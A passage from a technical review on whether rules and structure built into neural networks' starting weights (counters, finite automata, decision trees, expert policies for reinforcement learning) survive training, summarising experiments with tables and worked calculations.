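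Gradient descent worked only for the three tasks whose starting networks had smooth activation functions throughout. For all six tasks, the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of networks and keeps those that score better on the chosen objective. The version summarised here could alter weights and biases but not the wiring.

Abudy and colleagues chose not to report accuracy, because a network can always rank the right symbol first and still give the wrong probabilities. They measured how far the cross-entropy on a test set lay above the theoretical optimum, in per cent:

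| Task | Method | Before | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | not possible |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | gradient descent | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | not possible |
| One kind of bracket | gradient descent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | not possible |
| Two kinds of bracket | genetic | 0.0 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Nested sums | genetic | 0.1 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
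| Toy English | genetic | 0.0 | 38.4 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 0.8 |

Under gradient descent without a penalty, the networks got worse by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and the settings list a single random seed, so "pushed away" is a strong phrase. The penalties did more harm, but apparently not through overfitting. In the bracket task, both penalties also raised the loss on the training strings by more than one per cent, so the smaller weights gave worse predictions on training and test strings alike. The networks got much worse only under the genetic search, which in these tasks fitted chance patterns in the sample much more closely.

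For $a^nb^n$, the measure also can't show whether the network still counts. The test set contains strings with more than a thousand a's, but it weights each string by its probability in the language, which is about 5 in a trillion for a string with 73 or more a's. A counter that failed from n = 73 onward would leave the score practically unchanged. The same problem appeared in a further experiment, in which the genetic algorithm could also alter the wiring. With an L1 penalty, the final $a^nb^n$ network scored only 0.2 per cent above the optimum, even though it gave a correct symbol zero probability, which made its true loss infinite until Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with a very small number. Repeating the length test of Lan and colleagues on the trained networks would have shown whether the rule survived.

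### Counting bits instead of size

Both groups propose replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on complicated ones. The minimum-description-length (MDL) principle selects the network H that minimises

$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write the network down and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. The data term is the cross-entropy again. For the network term, both groups write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator, so that longer numbers take more bits.

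The encoding in the paper's worked example uses 19 bits for the weight 127 and 57 bits for the much smaller weight 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. The L2 penalty, by contrast, would be tens of millions of times larger for 127. Changing 127 to 126.9 would lengthen its encoding to 33 bits, so the change reduces the total length only if it shortens the description of the data by more than 14 bits. Small adjustments that fit accidents of the sample rarely shorten it that much.

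The correct $a^nb^n$ network took 139 bits to encode and the training data 1,532, a total of 1,671. Without a penalty, the search that could alter the wiring found a network that encoded the data in 1,488 bits but took 430 bits itself, a total of 1,918. The larger network is better on cross-entropy alone, which includes only the 44 bits saved on the data, but worse on MDL, which also includes the 291 bits added to the network.

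The comparison somewhat favours MDL, however, because a search under MDL can be expected to keep networks that were found by the same objective. Abudy and colleagues started their genetic searches on $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$ from networks that Lan, Geyer and colleagues had found by minimising description length in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). The starting network for one kind of bracket also came from a search under MDL.

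The networks for nested sums and toy English are a harder test, because Abudy and colleagues built them by hand. When the search could change the wiring, MDL cut both to less than half their length, the network for sums from 967 bits to 431 and the one for toy English from 870 to 414. The shorter network for sums predicted as well as the original. The one for toy English ended 2 per cent above the optimum and gave probability zero to some correct symbol. At best, then, MDL preserves a network's behaviour but not its original parts.

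The main drawback of using description length as a training objective is that gradient descent can't minimize it. Description length jumps as a weight changes, since 1/2 takes few bits and 0.5001 takes many, so there is no useful slope to follow. The 2021 search used 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas their gradient-descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. They have not tested the approach on large networks, and they suggest looking for a smooth approximation to description length.

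### Freezing part of a solution

If gradient descent moves correct weights, a designer might freeze them and train only the rest. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles tried this in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning* (1998), using a recurrent network with two hidden units on $a^nb^n$. They trained one network until it predicted every string up to n = 12 and saved its weights. They then copied some of these weights into new networks and froze them, started the other weights at random, and trained on 10,000 strings. After each string they tested the network on n = 1 to 12, and they counted it as successful if it passed at least once.

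| Frozen at the successful network's values | Networks | Successful | Most tests passed by one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 13% | 20 |
| Output weights | 50 | 52% | 85 |
| Output weights and each hidden unit's link to itself | 25 | 96% | 23 |
| Output weights and the links between the two hidden units | 25 | 0% | none |
| Output weights and all recurrent links | 50 | 0% | none |
| All recurrent links alone | 50 | 0% | none |
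| All weights into and between hidden units, with their biases | 50 | 44% | 44 |

Every frozen value belonged to a complete working solution, so setting the free weights to their values in the original network would have completed it. A solution was therefore available even where the result was zero, but gradient descent did not reach it from random starting values. Tonkes and colleagues suggest that freezing may have closed off regions of the weight space that training needs to pass through. During learning, the links between the hidden units may have to take values quite different from their final ones.

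Adding more correct weights can even undo the damage. With all recurrent links frozen, no network succeeded. When the researchers also froze the input weights and hidden biases, 44 per cent did, and the fastest needed only 70 strings, because just the output layer was left to learn. Whether a frozen part helps thus depends on what remains to be learned around it, and the correctness of the part is no guide to that. (All of these values came from a single successful network, so another solution might give a different pattern.)

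The last column bears more directly on survival. Each network took 10,000 tests, and none passed more than 85 of them in the conditions above. Even in the group where 96 per cent succeeded, no network passed more than 23. The networks found the solution during training and then lost it, even when the counting mechanism was frozen and only the output layer could change. Tonkes and colleagues attribute the loss to the mixture of training strings, most of which were short. In their account, the short strings moved the boundary between predicting a and predicting b so that the network misclassified longer strings, even though its count was still intact.

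They also tried a simple evolutionary search with a different objective. It accepted a change only if the network then handled longer strings, or handled the same strings with a smaller error on the next one. The search therefore could not lose a solution it had found. Eighteen of 50 runs reached n = 12, and the best network reached n = 53. Like the MDL results, this suggests that the objective is a large part of the problem.

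### Automata that survived training

Recurrent networks can also hold rules that don't require unlimited counting. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes how to write such a table into weights. Each state has its own unit, and each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit. To insert the rule "in state j, on reading symbol k, go to state i", the designer sets the weight from state unit j and input unit k to H for unit i and to −H for unit j. Every state unit has a bias of −H/2. When the rule applies, unit i receives H − H/2 = H/2 and switches on, while unit j switches off.

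They tested this on a random automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made no errors when H was above 6.3. They also proved that a large enough finite H gives correct answers for strings of any length.

Unlike the LSTM's counter, an automaton tolerates small errors. Consider a unit that should stay on, with H = 6.3, and ignore the small signals from other units. If its output slips to 0.8, the next two steps bring it to about 0.87 and 0.91, and it settles near 0.94. Each step pulls the state back toward "on" or "off", so the automaton's weights can drift moderately without changing any answer. In the counter, nothing pulls 2.9 back to 3, so errors accumulate.

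Training results for inserted automata are correspondingly better. In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints* (1992), Omlin and Giles found that even weak hints, given as a few inserted transitions, seemed to speed up learning about tenfold. Their *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (1996) tested what happened to the rules themselves. They generated a random grammar, inserted some correct and some wrong rules into a network, trained it on strings from the grammar, then extracted an automaton and compared its rules with the inserted ones. Training had preserved the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. This tests survival more directly than the accuracy figures for promoters do, although it covers only one grammar.

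The kind of task probably matters as much as the kind of rule. Omlin and Giles trained their networks to accept or reject strings, and a network with the right automaton already classifies every example correctly. Abudy and colleagues trained theirs to match probabilities. The frequencies in a finite sample always differ a little from the true probabilities, so training on the sample moves even a perfect network away from them.

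Frasconi, Gori and colleagues (1996) warned in *Representation of Finite State Automata in Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks* that training may in many cases destroy inserted knowledge. In their earlier system for speech recognition, the designer fixed every transition between different states, and training could adjust only how long the network stayed in each state. That protected the rules, but the network could not learn a new one. Their 1996 design instead constrains the weights so that the network behaves as some automaton, and adds a penalty that pushes the state units toward 0 or 1. This protects the form of the rules but lets training change their content, so the examples determine which automaton the network becomes.

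## Which training settings erase the starting weights

The loss explained much of the damage to the counting network, since other weights had a lower loss than the correct ones. But runs with the same loss and data can still differ in how much of their starting weights they preserve. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained 6,250 networks in their main experiment to find out which settings matter. Every network started with random weights, which contained no knowledge, and the researchers varied how large these weights were.

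### Measuring what remains of the start

The networks were ResNet-9s, nine-layer image classifiers with links that let signals skip layers. They learned to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. A factor σ set the typical size of the starting weights and ran from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is an ordinary choice. Das and colleagues define "initialization memory" as

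$$\text{Mem} = \max_{\sigma}\, \bar m(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma}\, \bar m(\sigma),$$

where $\bar m(\sigma)$ is the test accuracy of networks that started at scale σ, averaged over ten random seeds. From each run they took the network at the point where its loss on separate validation images was lowest.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. With batches of 128 images and a learning rate that started at 0.001, average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. The networks classified at least 99.5 per cent of their training images correctly at every scale, so the difference did not show up in training accuracy.

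Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. At the same learning rate and batch size, its spread was 4.3 points. SGD could also remove the effect of the starting weights. A tuned standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (each step continues part of the previous one), weight decay and randomly shifted and flipped images, reached 94.2 per cent from both the smallest and the largest starting weights, a spread of 0.0. Das and colleagues tested this recipe only at those two extremes.

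Training slow SGD for longer barely reduced the effect of the starting scale. Extending training from 300 passes through the data (epochs) to 5,000, at a constant learning rate of 0.001, left the spread in accuracy across starting scales at about 26 points for batches of 128 and reduced it from 22.8 to 21.9 points for batches of 16. This control used one seed and five starting scales, but accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds in the shorter SGD runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

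These networks use batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input across the batch, so multiplying all the weights of such a layer by 25 hardly changes what the network computes. The starting scale still matters because it changes how the network learns. The gradient becomes 25 times smaller while the weights are 25 times larger, so each step changes the weights 625 times less relative to their size. Weight decay would remove this slowdown by shrinking large weights until steps of the same size change them more.

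Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a spread of zero doesn't prove that they compute the same function. A smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting, either. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, had a spread of 20.4 points under slow SGD, but it failed to fit even the training images when it started from large weights.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues explain their results with a network of two weights, whose output for x = 1 is the product ab. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. The slope for a is then gb and the slope for b is ga, so one step of gradient descent gives

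$$a' = a - \eta g b, \qquad b' = b - \eta g a.$$

Consider the imbalance D = a² − b². In the difference of the two squares the terms in η cancel, which leaves

$$D' = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\, D.$$

When the steps are very small, D hardly changes, however long training lasts. If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 6 and the examples require ab = 1, training ends near a = 0.17 and b = 5.92. The network then fits the data perfectly, but its weights still depend on their starting values, since a = b = 1 would give exactly the same output.

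Three things can remove that trace, and each has its own "clock", a sum over all training steps k:

$$T_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k.$$

Here b is the batch size and λ is the strength of weight decay. The noise clock comes from the small leak of order η² in the formula for D. If training used the full data set at each step, g would reach zero once the network fitted the examples, and the leak would stop. With random batches, the best weights differ slightly from one batch to the next, so g keeps fluctuating, with a variance proportional to 1/b, and the leak continues.

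The table compares this clock with the spreads that Das and colleagues measured for SGD without momentum or weight decay. The clock values are calculated as if the learning rate were constant, although it gradually fell in the 300-epoch runs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Noise clock | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
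| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The order is nearly perfect, which is decent evidence for a formula derived from two weights, although several of these spreads come from one seed. The formula also explains why the long control changed so little. Training about 17 times longer advances the clock about 17 times as far, while a learning rate ten times higher advances it 100 times as far. Cutting the batch from 128 to 16 advances it 64 times as far over the same number of epochs, because there are eight times as many steps and each is noisier.

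Weight decay works faster because it depends on η rather than η². With η = λ = 0.01, the weight of 4 from the one-weight example falls to about 1.5 after 10,000 steps, or 32 epochs at a batch size of 128, if the data don't affect it. By the end of a 300-epoch run with the falling learning rate that Das and colleagues used, the weight would be about 0.035. Their networks with these settings had a spread of only 0.3 points.

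If the clock is right, only the product of learning rate and decay should matter. Two of their runs at batch size 128 test this. One used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, and the other used a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.001. The clock reached 0.94 in both, and the spreads were 18.5 and 17.4 points. When the decay in the second run was raised to 0.005, the clock reached 4.7 and the spread fell to 0.9 points. At a constant learning rate, a weight that the data don't affect would keep 39 per cent of its size at a clock value of 0.94 and less than 1 per cent at 4.7.

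Adam speeds up erasure in a different way. It scales each weight's gradient separately, so the updates of a and b no longer match and the terms in η don't cancel. With scaling factors α and β, the imbalance D changes by about −2ηgab(α − β) per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, η is a thousand times larger than η². But this change can have either sign, and it shrinks to zero as g does. When Das and colleagues ran Adam on the two-weight problem with the full data, D moved from −35 to about −27 and stayed there. With random batches, it reached roughly zero. They say their calculations don't prove that memory declines steadily or establish what the test accuracy will be.

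The study's results support using small learning rates, large batches and no weight decay if a designer wants the starting weights to matter. Das and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that with enough regularisation any advantage from the starting weights disappears. I would not extend that last claim to inserted rules, because the study tracks only the scale of random weights, while a rule lies in their pattern. In a layer with batch normalisation, decay can shrink every weight by the same factor and leave the pattern intact. In the counting network, however, the size of the weights was also essential, because it kept the gates saturated. Finding out what happens to a rule would require inserting one and repeating the sweep.

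### Lazy training

Very wide networks can fit their data while each weight barely moves, which theorists call lazy training. For example, a network might have 10,000 weights of typical size 1, some positive and some negative, and its output for x = 1 might be their sum divided by 100, the square root of their number. Suppose an inserted rule makes that output 4, but the correct output in the training examples is 1. Every weight has the same slope, so gradient descent lowers them all equally, and each has to fall by only 0.03, since 10,000 × 0.03 / 100 = 3. With a million weights and a divisor of 1,000, each would have to fall by only 0.003.

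Each weight has moved by about 3 per cent of its typical size, so a test of weight distance would show almost no drift, but the rule is gone. The small movements add up because they all push the output in the same direction, whereas the much larger random starting values mostly cancel.

In a network with non-linear units, such small movements change the output almost in a straight line:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

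The gradient on the right is evaluated at the starting weights $w_0$, so those weights determine which changes training can make easily. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, note that such a network cannot learn new features in the limit of infinite width. Its hidden units keep responding to much the same inputs as before. The units for intermediate concepts in the inserted knowledge could therefore keep their meaning while the final answer changes completely. Fitting one example also shifts the output for every other input with a similar gradient, including inputs for which only the inserted rule provided information.

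The ResNets that started with large weights may have been in a similar state, since they fitted the training images even though each step changed their weights relatively little. This is a guess, because Das and colleagues recorded the overall size of the weights but not how far they had moved from their starting values.

### Starting weights that carry information

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study starting weights that contain something true about the task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a network whose prediction is a weighted sum of d inputs, of which only s matter. Each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two trainable weights, so the network amounts to d copies of the ab example side by side. Earlier training has given some inputs a non-zero coefficient $\beta_i^0$.

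When there are fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients may fit the data exactly. For infinitely small steps and a starting imbalance close to zero, Declèves and colleagues work out which set training selects. It is the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each coefficient is

$$\begin{cases} |\beta_i| & \text{if the input started with coefficient zero,}\\ |\beta_i| - \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

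Suppose the inserted rule is "the output is four times the first input". Changing the 4 to 0.5 or to 40 carries no penalty. Changing it to −1 carries a penalty of 2, and giving a previously unused input a coefficient of 1 carries a penalty of 1. Training therefore tends to preserve the fact that the first input matters and that its effect is positive, but it has no tendency to keep the coefficient at 4.

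Even this partial survival can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose s of the d inputs are relevant, and the starting weights include all but m of them, with the right signs and no irrelevant inputs. Without noise, about s + m log d examples are then enough, up to a constant factor, whereas starting without this information usually requires on the order of s log d. For 10,000 inputs, of which 20 are relevant and the starting weights miss two, these expressions are about 38 and 184.

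With noisy data, training must also stop before it starts fitting the noise. Under conditions on the amount of data and the strength of the signal, Declèves and colleagues prove that training keeps the correctly inherited inputs, corrects effects with the wrong sign and finds the missing inputs before it adds any new irrelevant one. But irrelevant inputs that the designer built into the starting weights may remain. These results assume gradient descent with tiny steps and no weight decay, the settings in which Das and colleagues found that networks retained the most from their starting weights. They may not hold for Adam or the tuned recipe.

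Zhou and colleagues study a student network that learns from the answers of a teacher network with the same structure. In one experiment, the student starts with a copy of all the teacher's first-layer weights, plus noise half as large as the weights, so each student unit has a correlation of about 0.89 with its counterpart in the teacher. The units stayed matched to their counterparts during training, and five equations reproduced how learning progressed in the experiment. In these equations, the correlation rises towards 1 once the student has learned the simpler parts of the teacher's function, so training removes the noise and keeps the knowledge.

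When a student starts from random weights, training must first match its units to the teacher's. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the number of examples this takes grows roughly as the cube of the network's width, or faster, depending on the type of unit. The informed student skips this stage. The setup also favors it because the teacher that supplied its weights also supplies noiseless answers, every step uses a new example, and the procedure rescales the weights to a fixed overall size after each step, so they can't shrink to zero.

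## Decision trees and expert policies as starting weights

Declèves and Zhou and their colleagues assumed that informative starting weights were already available. Decision trees are one practical source of them. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, which a program learns from data or an expert writes down. Sethi and Brent had turned such trees into networks by 1991, around the time KBANN did the same for logical rules.

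### A tree with two splits

Suppose a decision tree estimates house prices by first testing whether a neighbourhood's houses have more than 6 rooms. If they don't, it predicts 15,000 dollars. If they do, it tests whether the schools have more than 18 pupils per teacher, and predicts 25,000 dollars if so and 35,000 if not. Each test is called a split and each prediction a leaf.

Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*, set out the translation. Each split gets a unit in the first layer, which outputs +1 for yes and −1 for no:

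$$u_1 = \operatorname{sign}(\text{rooms} - 6), \qquad u_2 = \operatorname{sign}(\text{pupils} - 18).$$

Each leaf gets a unit in the second layer, which must switch on only if every answer on the path to that leaf is the right one. A leaf is therefore a conjunction of splits:

$$\ell_{15} = \operatorname{sign}(-u_1 - \tfrac12), \quad \ell_{35} = \operatorname{sign}(u_1 - u_2 - \tfrac32), \quad \ell_{25} = \operatorname{sign}(u_1 + u_2 - \tfrac32).$$

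For 7 rooms and 16 pupils, $u_1$ is 1 and $u_2$ is −1. The three leaf units then receive −1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so only $\ell_{35}$ switches on. A final layer converts this into the prediction of 35,000 dollars.

Gradient descent can't train this network because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Lutz and colleagues replace sign(z) with tanh(sz), a smooth curve from −1 to 1 that becomes steeper as the strength s increases. A large s copies the tree accurately but saturates the units. The weight v in KBANN involves the same trade-off.

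In practice they translate many trees at once and place them side by side, with weights of zero between different trees. They keep only the first two layers and put randomly initialised layers on top, so the network starts with the trees' ways of dividing up the cases but not their predictions. On the three data sets where they checked, these networks did no better before training than ordinary ones.

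### What the trees did for accuracy

Lutz and colleagues compared starting points on ten data sets of the kind found in spreadsheets. Some trees came from a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, and others from gradient boosting, which adds trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Four of the data sets show the range of results:

| Task and measure | Random start | Random-forest start | Boosted-tree start | Boosted trees, no network |
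|---|---|---|---|---|
| House values (squared error, lower is better) | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.206 | 0.208 |
| Loan repayment (ranking score, %) | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| Type of landscape (accuracy, %) | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 71.3 |
| Type of forest (accuracy, %) | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 97.0 |

The better of the two tree-based starts beat the random start on every data set except the one about forests, where they tied. The boosted trees alone had a better average score than either network that started from trees on six of the ten data sets, though often by less than the variation between runs.

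The networks that started from trees always had 2,048 units per layer, while a search chose the width of the others. In predicting house values, extra width helped only the network that started from trees, so width alone doesn't explain the gain there. But the comparison doesn't include a network with the same sparse connections but random weights, the control Towell and Shavlik used to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the connection pattern.

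### Is the tree still there after training?

Lutz and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in each layer to see how training had changed the trees. In networks with a random start, the weights of the first two layers were evenly spread before training and formed a bell shape around zero afterwards. In networks that started from trees, most of these weights were zero before training, and the distribution looked much the same afterwards. They conclude that training preserves the sparse structure.

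A histogram shows how many weights there are of each size, but not where they are in the network. If training moved the weight of the first split from rooms to pupils, the split would test a different variable, but the histogram would stay the same. The house-value network's settings allow a closer estimate of what could have changed.

That network started from 256 boosted trees with up to seven splits each. The translation multiplied the weights of its split units by a strength of 575. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0000111, and an Adam step rarely changes a weight by more than the learning rate. A hundred passes through the data take about 6,500 steps, so each weight could move by about 0.07 at most. This is tiny compared with 575, and for ordinary inputs it shifts the boundary of a split by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The splits almost certainly survived,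 but mainly because their weights were so large and the learning rate was so small.

The leaf units are less secure. Their strength was 5.6, so a leaf that should be on receives 5.6 × ½ = 2.8. Besides its three inserted links, it has links from up to 1,789 other splits, each with an output near +1 or −1. The weights of these links started at zero. If they each moved by 0.07, up or down independently, their combined effect would typically be about 3, enough to switch the leaf off. As in lazy training, movements too small to see in a histogram could together overturn the rule. We don't know whether they did, because Lutz and colleagues don't compare the units' outputs with the tree's before and after training.

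Even before training, the random-forest version of the same network hardly contained conjunctions. The search for good settings gave its leaf units a strength of 0.0749. At that strength, a leaf unit outputs 0.04 when all its conditions hold and −0.11 when one fails, so it roughly counts conditions instead of checking that all are met. The network still predicted better than one with random starting weights.

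Training was also unlikely to overwrite much here. The trees had learned from the same data as the networks, so that data would rarely contradict them. It is more likely to contradict an expert's rules, which don't come from the training data.

### A network that writes the weights

Decision trees are convenient because there is already a known way to translate them into network weights. In *Knowledge Injection via ML-based Initialization of Neural Networks*, Hoffmann, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2021) proposed learning the translation instead. Their "transformation network" takes a symbolic description of what is known, such as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the weights of a second network that should compute the same function. They mention safety-critical systems as a motive, because good training data for such systems is often hard to collect.

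The tests used polynomials in two variables, not safety-critical rules. The transformation network learned from 10,000 polynomials and had to produce about 900 weights for a network with 225 hidden units. On 2,500 new polynomials, the resulting networks reached an average R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect copy, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Many of these networks would therefore start training with substantially wrong versions of the rules, whereas translating a decision tree is exact until someone softens the units.

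The imperfect copies still worked as starting points. On 2,500 artificial regression problems, networks that started from a translated polynomial approximation needed 64 per cent less training on average than networks with random weights, and 91 per cent of them predicted better, though the average improvement in error was only 2.7 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test how much of the polynomial remained after training. That is the main thing a designer needs to know when building in a safety rule, though it hardly matters if the goal is only a quick start.

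### Advice for agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn instead of copying correct answers. It changes its weights so that it chooses better-rewarded actions more often. An agent that acts at random may wait a very long time for its first reward, so an expert's rules are especially valuable at the start.

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) extended KBANN's approach to reinforcement learning. Their agent used a network to estimate the future reward from each action. An observer could give advice at any time in a simple programming language. The system inserted the advice into the network, and further learning refined it. Good advice increased the agent's reward no matter when in training the observer gave it, and later advice could increase it further.

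Advice inserted this way becomes an estimate of reward. For example, "If an enemy is near, move away" becomes an estimate that moving away will be rewarded, which experience can refute. Torrey, Walker and colleagues present this as an advantage in later work on transferring advice between tasks, since their learner can "refine or even discard" the knowledge it receives. (They used support vector regression instead of a neural network.) A designer who wants the agent to move away even when staying earns more reward needs a different method.

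Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the expert's rules directly into the policy, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. Their network, a ProLoNet, is a decision tree with soft splits. Each split computes

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha(w \cdot x - c)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, x describes the situation, w selects what the split looks at, c is the threshold and α sets how sharp the split is.

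In one of their examples, a cart must balance a pole, and the rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and to move right otherwise. The cart's position is the first of four inputs, so w is (1, 0, 0, 0) and c is 0. With α = 1 and the cart at position 2, D is 0.88. The leaf for "left" has action weights (1, 0) and the leaf for "right" has (0, 1), so weighting them by D and 1 − D gives (0.88, 0.12).

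Silva and Gombolay give these two numbers as the probabilities of the actions, but they also describe a final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities and would change the numbers to 0.68 and 0.32. The agent would then depart from even a perfectly clear rule 27 per cent of the time. Some departures are intended, because an agent that always follows its rules can't discover anything better.

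The hardest task was a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, played against the game's built-in opponents. Before training, the expert's rules won 14 per cent of games against the easiest opponent and 11 per cent against the "hard" one. After training, the agent won 100 per cent and 26 per cent respectively. None of the other agents, including one that had first learned to imitate the same rules, won a game in 5,000 attempts.

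During this training, Silva and Gombolay checked each update and undid it if it had reduced the agent's chance of winning. Like the evolutionary search of Tonkes and colleagues, this procedure prevents the loss of a good solution. But it tests only the chance of winning, so it would keep an update that broke one of the expert's rules and won more games.

Non-experts could also supply useful rules. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, built policies for two drones that had to follow wildfires, with the negative distance to the fires as the score. Training raised the median score of their policies from −23 to −7.9. The same kind of network with random starting weights went from −87 to −52, so it scored worse after training than the participants' policies did before training.

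### Deliberately wrong rules

Silva and Gombolay also damaged their own rules, by reversing the sign of roughly 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the values in the starting network. The table gives the average cumulative reward in thousands:

| Task | Expert rules | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 15% reversed | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 449 | 426 | 369 | 424 | 401 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 86 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
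| StarCraft combat exercise | 8.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 | −1.3 |

In the combat exercise, even the most damaged rules were much better than none. In the landing task, reversing 5 per cent of the values removed the whole advantage, although the margins of error there are around 20 and the differences among the last four columns mean little.

As with KBANN's reversed conditions, the lower scores suggest that training did not quickly erase what the designer had inserted. But these totals appear to include the reward from all of training, and an agent that spends the first half correcting a bad rule will score lower even if it ends up with the same policy. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a wrong rule survived or took a long time to remove.

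### How far the rules moved

For three tasks, Silva and Gombolay saved the network at intervals and calculated the mean squared difference between its current and starting values. They report that the policies kept moving away from the originals throughout training and that the trained policies are "not rehashes" of what the expert wrote. The agent had to move away from its starting policy to succeed at the pole task, because the untrained rules never kept the pole up for more than about 80 time steps and the task requires 500.

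This is a weight distance, so it has the weaknesses already described. Changing the example rule's w from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0, 0) gives a difference of 2.25 and makes the agent follow the rule more strictly. Changing it to (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) gives a difference of only 0.30 but reverses the rule. A better test is easy with a ProLoNet, since every split still has a threshold and a weight for each named input. One could read the rules back, or run the original and trained policies on the same situations and count how often they choose the same action.

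According to the paper's appendix, starting policies with many parameters "often seemed to degrade quickly" in the full StarCraft game, while smaller ones stayed closer to the original and still improved. Silva and Gombolay presume that small changes to many parameters have a larger effect than small changes to few. That fits the arithmetic of lazy training, but they don't measure it. If it holds generally, a long, detailed set of rules is more easily lost in training than a short one.

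### A good start and a lasting constraint

A good starting policy is useful if it helps training reach a better network, even if the policy itself later disappears, whereas a constraint must still hold in the finished network, even when breaking it would earn more reward. Silva and Gombolay note that training can overcome a harmful starting policy, at least in simple tasks. Training can likewise overcome a safety rule that lowers reward.

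How long a costly rule lasts depends on how strongly the designer inserts it. Suppose an agent must choose between braking, which earns nothing, and driving on, which earns 1. The rule says to brake, and the designer inserts it as a score advantage of z for braking, so the agent drives on with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{z})$. Learning from the expected reward lowers z by $\eta p(1-p)$ at each step. For small steps, the number needed before the agent is as likely to drive on as to brake is

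$$t = \frac{2z + 2\sinh z}{\eta}.$$

With η = 0.01, an advantage of 1 lasts about 435 steps and an advantage of 10 about 2.2 million. The stronger rule is saturated, so the agent tries driving on only once in about 22,000 decisions and rarely has the chance to learn that doing so earns more reward. The stronger rule may last long enough for a particular training run. But the reward never pushes z back up, whereas a separate program that overrides the agent's action would work at any value of z.

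Advice can also act throughout training instead of only at the start. *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (2019) describes a network for linked data in which human advice contributes to the updates, and a number α sets the advice's influence relative to the data. Correct advice keeps moving the output towards the right label when examples are noisy or scarce. If the advice is wrong, the network can still partly learn the right answer from good data. With a small α, however, misleading data can outweigh correct advice.

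## Image, sound and brain structure as starting weights

Designers often know things about the structure of their data that they couldn't write as if-then rules. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels are usually related, and an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Convolutional networks, long the standard tool for image recognition, have both facts built into their wiring.

### A convolution written out in full

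In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer adds two restrictions. Each unit receives only a small patch of the image (locality), and units at different positions use the same small set of weights, called a filter (weight sharing).

A 3 × 3 filter fits in four positions on a 4 × 4 pixel image, so the convolutional layer has four units but only nine different weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 64 weights. It computes the same function if 36 of them hold the filter's nine values, four times each, and the other 28 are zero.

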